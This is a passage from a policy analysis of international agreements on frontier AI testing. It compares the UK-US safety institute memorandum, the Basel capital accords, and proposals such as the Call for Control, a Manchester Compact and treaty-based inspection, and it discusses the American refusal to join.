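Reputation matters because a government that breaks one promise will find it harder to make the next. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, argues that treaties publicly put a state's reputation at stake, and that governments choose informal agreements partly to avoid this. The US Senate never approved the SALT II nuclear arms treaty, but in 1981 the Reagan administration promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Reagan observed the treaty's limits until 1986, when he abandoned them and accused the Soviets of violations. Reciprocity probably explains his compliance better than reputation does, since he had never stopped criticising the treaty.

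Governments keep some promises because they would gain nothing by breaking them. If two institutes use the same test software, neither gains by switching, because it could no longer compare its scores with the other's. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, accept this explanation but consider it the least significant of their four explanations, presumably because few problems between states are so easy to solve.

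Once a government writes a promise into a statute or regulation, companies have to comply with it. The government's own agencies and courts enforce it, as they do with the Wassenaar control lists.

However, a good record of compliance can be misleading. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states often comply because they promised little more than they would have done anyway (reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg 2007, *International Law and International Relations*). The UK-US memorandum on AI safety fits this description because its published summary includes only one countable commitment, a joint test of a public model. Abram and Antonia Chayes, in the same collection, point out that many breaches are not deliberate. An institute as short of money as CAISI could fail to share its findings because nobody had time to write them up.

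### The Basel accords

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Capital is mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Company loans counted in full and home mortgages at half their value, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans but $4 million for the same amount in mortgages.

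The committee has no legal authority over its members. Guzman notes that the accord is not a treaty and asks why governments so often choose forms that make their promises less credible. Even so, Zaring regards finance as the field where such "soft law" has succeeded most (*Legal Obligation in International Law and International Finance*, 2015).

American and British pressure helped produce the 1988 Basel accord. Regulators in the two countries had agreed on a common capital rule in January 1987, and other countries' banks faced having to meet it in New York and London. Japanese banks held less capital of the usual kind, so the committee let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. Everyone could benefit from a common rule, but the countries with the largest financial centres had the most say over its terms.

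Governments have also departed from the accords, usually to help their own banks or borrowers.

| Government | Departure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Adopted the 2004 accord, Basel II, late and required it only for the largest banks | No penalty |
| European Union | Required less capital for loans to small firms and exempted many derivatives from a charge | The committee graded its rules "materially non-compliant" in 2014; the EU kept both exceptions |
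| United States | Wrote its own rules for securitised loans because a 2010 law barred regulators from relying on credit ratings | The committee still graded it "largely compliant" overall in 2014 |
| United States | Missed the January 2023 date for the last part of Basel III, the accord written after the 2008 crisis | Britain and the EU delayed some of their own rules |

The committee has published its grades since 2012, which makes them a fair test of whether concern for reputation leads governments to comply. Several governments corrected their rules while reviewers were still examining them. The EU, however, accepted a bad grade to keep cheaper credit for small firms, so reputation seems to work best when governments give up little by complying.

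Reciprocity encouraged delay as well as compliance. American regulators proposed a tough version of the final rules in July 2023 and, after a campaign by large banks, said in September 2024 that they would soften it. In January 2025 Britain's regulator postponed its version to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The EU later postponed its trading-risk rules to the same date. No supervisor wanted its own banks to face stricter rules than their American competitors, so one country's delay spread to others.

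National law did most to make the accords effective, because a bank must obey its supervisor whatever the committee's legal status. It also allowed the departures, because legislators could change the text as they adopted it. The departures mostly concern particular assets and dates, though, and the main members all kept a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets.

### Does AI testing have the same support?

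The exchange is uneven because American officials could replace British testers more easily than Britain could replace American models. In the formula above, *b* is large for Britain and much smaller for the United States. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, finds that informal cooperation can last if states have only a mild temptation to cheat and have an alternative to the arrangement. The United States can use its own agencies and private testers. Britain's alternatives are poor, so its threat to leave would not be very convincing.

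A partner often cannot see a breach either. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010) describes a lack of information about how states perform as a major barrier to cooperation. Banks publish their capital ratios, and anyone can read a country's banking rules. A joint AI test is just as visible, but an institute that discovers a dangerous capability and tells nobody leaves no trace. The White House's September 2026 request became public only through the press.

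Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the partner takes two months to notice, sharing is worthwhile only if *p*² ≥ *c* / *b*, which raises the required chance of another month from 40% to about 63% in the first example. Vague terms add to the temptation, because a partner may notice something and be unsure whether it is a breach. Lipson describes this problem in the intelligence accords between the United States and Israel, which began in 1951. Both countries expected some spying, so it was hard to say when one had gone too far.

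Few regulators need the results of AI safety tests. A bank supervisor uses capital rules when deciding whether a foreign bank may open a branch, but neither Britain nor the United States makes a legal decision that depends on a frontier model's test. The EU comes closest, because the AI Act lets its AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them. This gives the office a legal use for good tests and a power that UK AISI lacks. If the office came to rely on a partner's results, it would have a practical reason to keep the partnership going.

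Governments are most likely to keep promises about testing methods, because their institutes benefit from coordinating. Institutes that already use the same software and reporting rules will probably continue to do so, since changing is a nuisance and brings little benefit. However, shared methods do not help an institute that has no model to test.

### The case for staying informal

Speed is the clearest advantage of non-binding agreements. Britain and the United States signed their memorandum five months after announcing their institutes. A treaty would have needed Senate approval, which has become rare. Bradley and colleagues report that President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about five. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

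Informal agreements can also be kept secret. Lipson cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Washington and Moscow settled informally. The United States privately promised to remove its missiles from Turkey and did so within months, although no legislature had seen the promise. AI institutes also need secrecy when they discuss a model that could help someone make a weapon.

Models also change faster than treaties. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott, a law professor, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, argue that softer commitments are easier to reach, limit sovereignty less and help governments deal with uncertainty. Guzman and Meyer add that states choose soft commitments when current rules may not suit future circumstances. Informality also makes joining easier, which helped Kenya, a country with few resources, join the Network.

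Penalties can also do harm. Guzman and Meyer argue that sanctions between states usually leave the two sides worse off in total. If Britain answered a broken promise by withholding its own test results, neither government would know more about the model. Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites evidence that legal coercion can crowd out the trust people otherwise rely on. That evidence comes from contracts between individuals, so it is only suggestive for governments.

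### The case for binding commitments

Any new government can easily drop an informal promise. The UK-US memorandum has survived a change of government in each country, but only because the new leaders wanted to continue. Abbott and Snidal observe that governments sometimes choose harder law to restrict their domestic opponents and successors. A British minister planning to spend heavily on testers for the next ten years has good reason to want later governments bound in this way.

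Legislatures also have little say. Neither Congress nor Parliament had to approve the UK-US memorandum, so few legislators have any stake in defending the cooperation when it runs into trouble.

The most serious weakness of an informal promise is that it gives no right to access models. When British testers were waiting for new American models in 2026, their government could lobby for access but could not demand it.

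A treaty would not remove all these problems. The United States would almost certainly insist on a national security exception and a right to withdraw. Binding rules can also create opponents. In another article that Simmons and Steinberg reprint, Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin note that the trade system before the WTO opened markets widely even though it was weakly legalised, and warn that more law can mobilise groups that expect to lose. A developer that voluntarily gives UK AISI access to its model might lobby against a duty to do so.

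The arguments for informal agreements are strongest for test methods, which the institutes must revise often and already have reasons to share. They are weaker for access to models, because a promise to warn an ally's testers before restricting their access, or not to single them out, would remain useful however much the models changed. Such a promise could also be short enough for a binding executive agreement, which does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

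### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The most ambitious recent text with government backing, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared at the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026. It lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, along with the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The original list did not include Britain, France, Japan, or the two countries with the strongest models, the United States and China. The text remains open to other leaders.

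The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. These demands go well beyond any of the memoranda, but the signatories address them to companies and do not promise to pass a law. A test is mandatory only if someone can penalise a developer for skipping it, and the signatories do not specify who that would be.

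The signatories ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. No existing arrangement requires governments to meet after a worrying test, so that last task would fill a gap. But the signatories have not proposed a threshold or inspection powers.

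Norway and Canada, whose prime ministers signed the Call, have been more cautious in later agreements. In November, Norway and Britain issued a joint statement that, in the Cabinet Office's text, "does not create rights or obligations". Three weeks after its prime minister signed the Call, Canada agreed with Britain only to explore coordinated evaluations.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four "guardrails". People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good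 and be kept from people who would misuse it.

UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to companies and other countries. The institute is therefore the most likely verifier at first. However, the announcement gives it no right to inspect anyone, and some governments might object to a British agency checking their companies.

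According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico analysis, Britain will first seek consensus on technical standards. Burnham is modelling this on Gordon Brown's work on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. G20 leaders met in London in April 2009 and created a board to monitor financial stability, and in 2010 they endorsed Basel III. The comparison is encouraging because a G20 communiqué is not law either, but Brown's partners already had bank supervisors with the legal power to carry out their leaders' agreements. Most G20 governments have no equivalent for frontier AI.

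Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will put international agreement ahead of passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Burnham may want to avoid rules that other countries then reject. But he will be asking other leaders to support independent checks that no British statute requires. A law giving UK AISI access to models sold in Britain would make the proposal more credible, even if it covered few cases at first.

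### Treaties and inspectors

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty in which states would first accept general aims and then negotiate protocols on particular problems. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. They agreed on the general Vienna Convention in 1985 and the detailed Montreal Protocol in 1987. The AI convention would bind the states that joined it, but verification would depend largely on the protocols, which would also be the hardest part to negotiate.

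Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. Its inspectors would check whether each country's own regulator enforced minimum standards, much as international auditors check national aviation authorities. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and restrict exports of advanced chips to them. The plan handles enforcement better than most, because a government that refused inspection would lose trade. But every member would first need a working regulator.

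An inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would face a harder task than the original. Nuclear inspectors can measure and seal uranium, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. AI inspectors could more easily check the large data centres where companies train models, but they would need access to commercial secrets and perhaps to military sites.

Campaigners would rather have governments ban certain activities outright. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, a deadline governments are about to miss. In September 2026, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. Verifying such a limit would be especially difficult because inspectors would have to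 distinguish an AI system that helps researchers from one that has largely replaced them.

Uppsala University (2026) describes a different response to dependence on foreign models, in which mid-sized economies would pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models of their own. The partners could agree from the start to give each other's testers access. Such a project would be expensive, and it would not open American or Chinese models to inspection.

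| Proposal | Who would be bound | Who would verify |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Nobody legally; signatories want testing duties for developers | Independent evaluators and perhaps a new institution |
| Manchester Compact | Governments, politically | Independent experts, with UK AISI's help on offer |
| Framework convention | States that join | For later protocols to decide |
| Certification of countries | National regulators in member states | Inspectors from an international organisation |
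| Red lines | Governments that agree to the limits | Not settled |

### The American refusal

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would take no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the same meeting António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for an international framework on AI risk with independent oversight. An oversight body could not inspect the companies that own most of the strongest models without American consent. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can also keep any firm commitment out of the Manchester Compact.

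The refusal does not rule out cooperation with individual allies. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham's UN speech brought a British-American partnership on AI in defence as well as his plan for global rules. The administration seems willing to work with allies where it can set the terms and leave when it likes.

Some American companies take a different view from their president. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI firms asked the UN that week to set controls on their technology. OpenAI has also joined Anthropic in asking for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The companies could act on this now by signing contracts that guarantee access for several allied institutes. Such contracts would bind only the companies that signed, and the US government could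 still override them with an export order. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN but said that the situation needed practical solutions (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

Countries that signed the Call for Control can require independent tests of models sold in their own markets without waiting for the United States. American developers would have to comply or give up those customers. The United States might well treat this as a trade barrier, as it has treated digital taxes. It could also promote weaker international principles as an alternative. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes how governments that disagree can use soft law against hard law in this way. The EU is best placed to resist such pressure because it already has a binding law on general-purpose models and a market that developers would be reluctant to leave.
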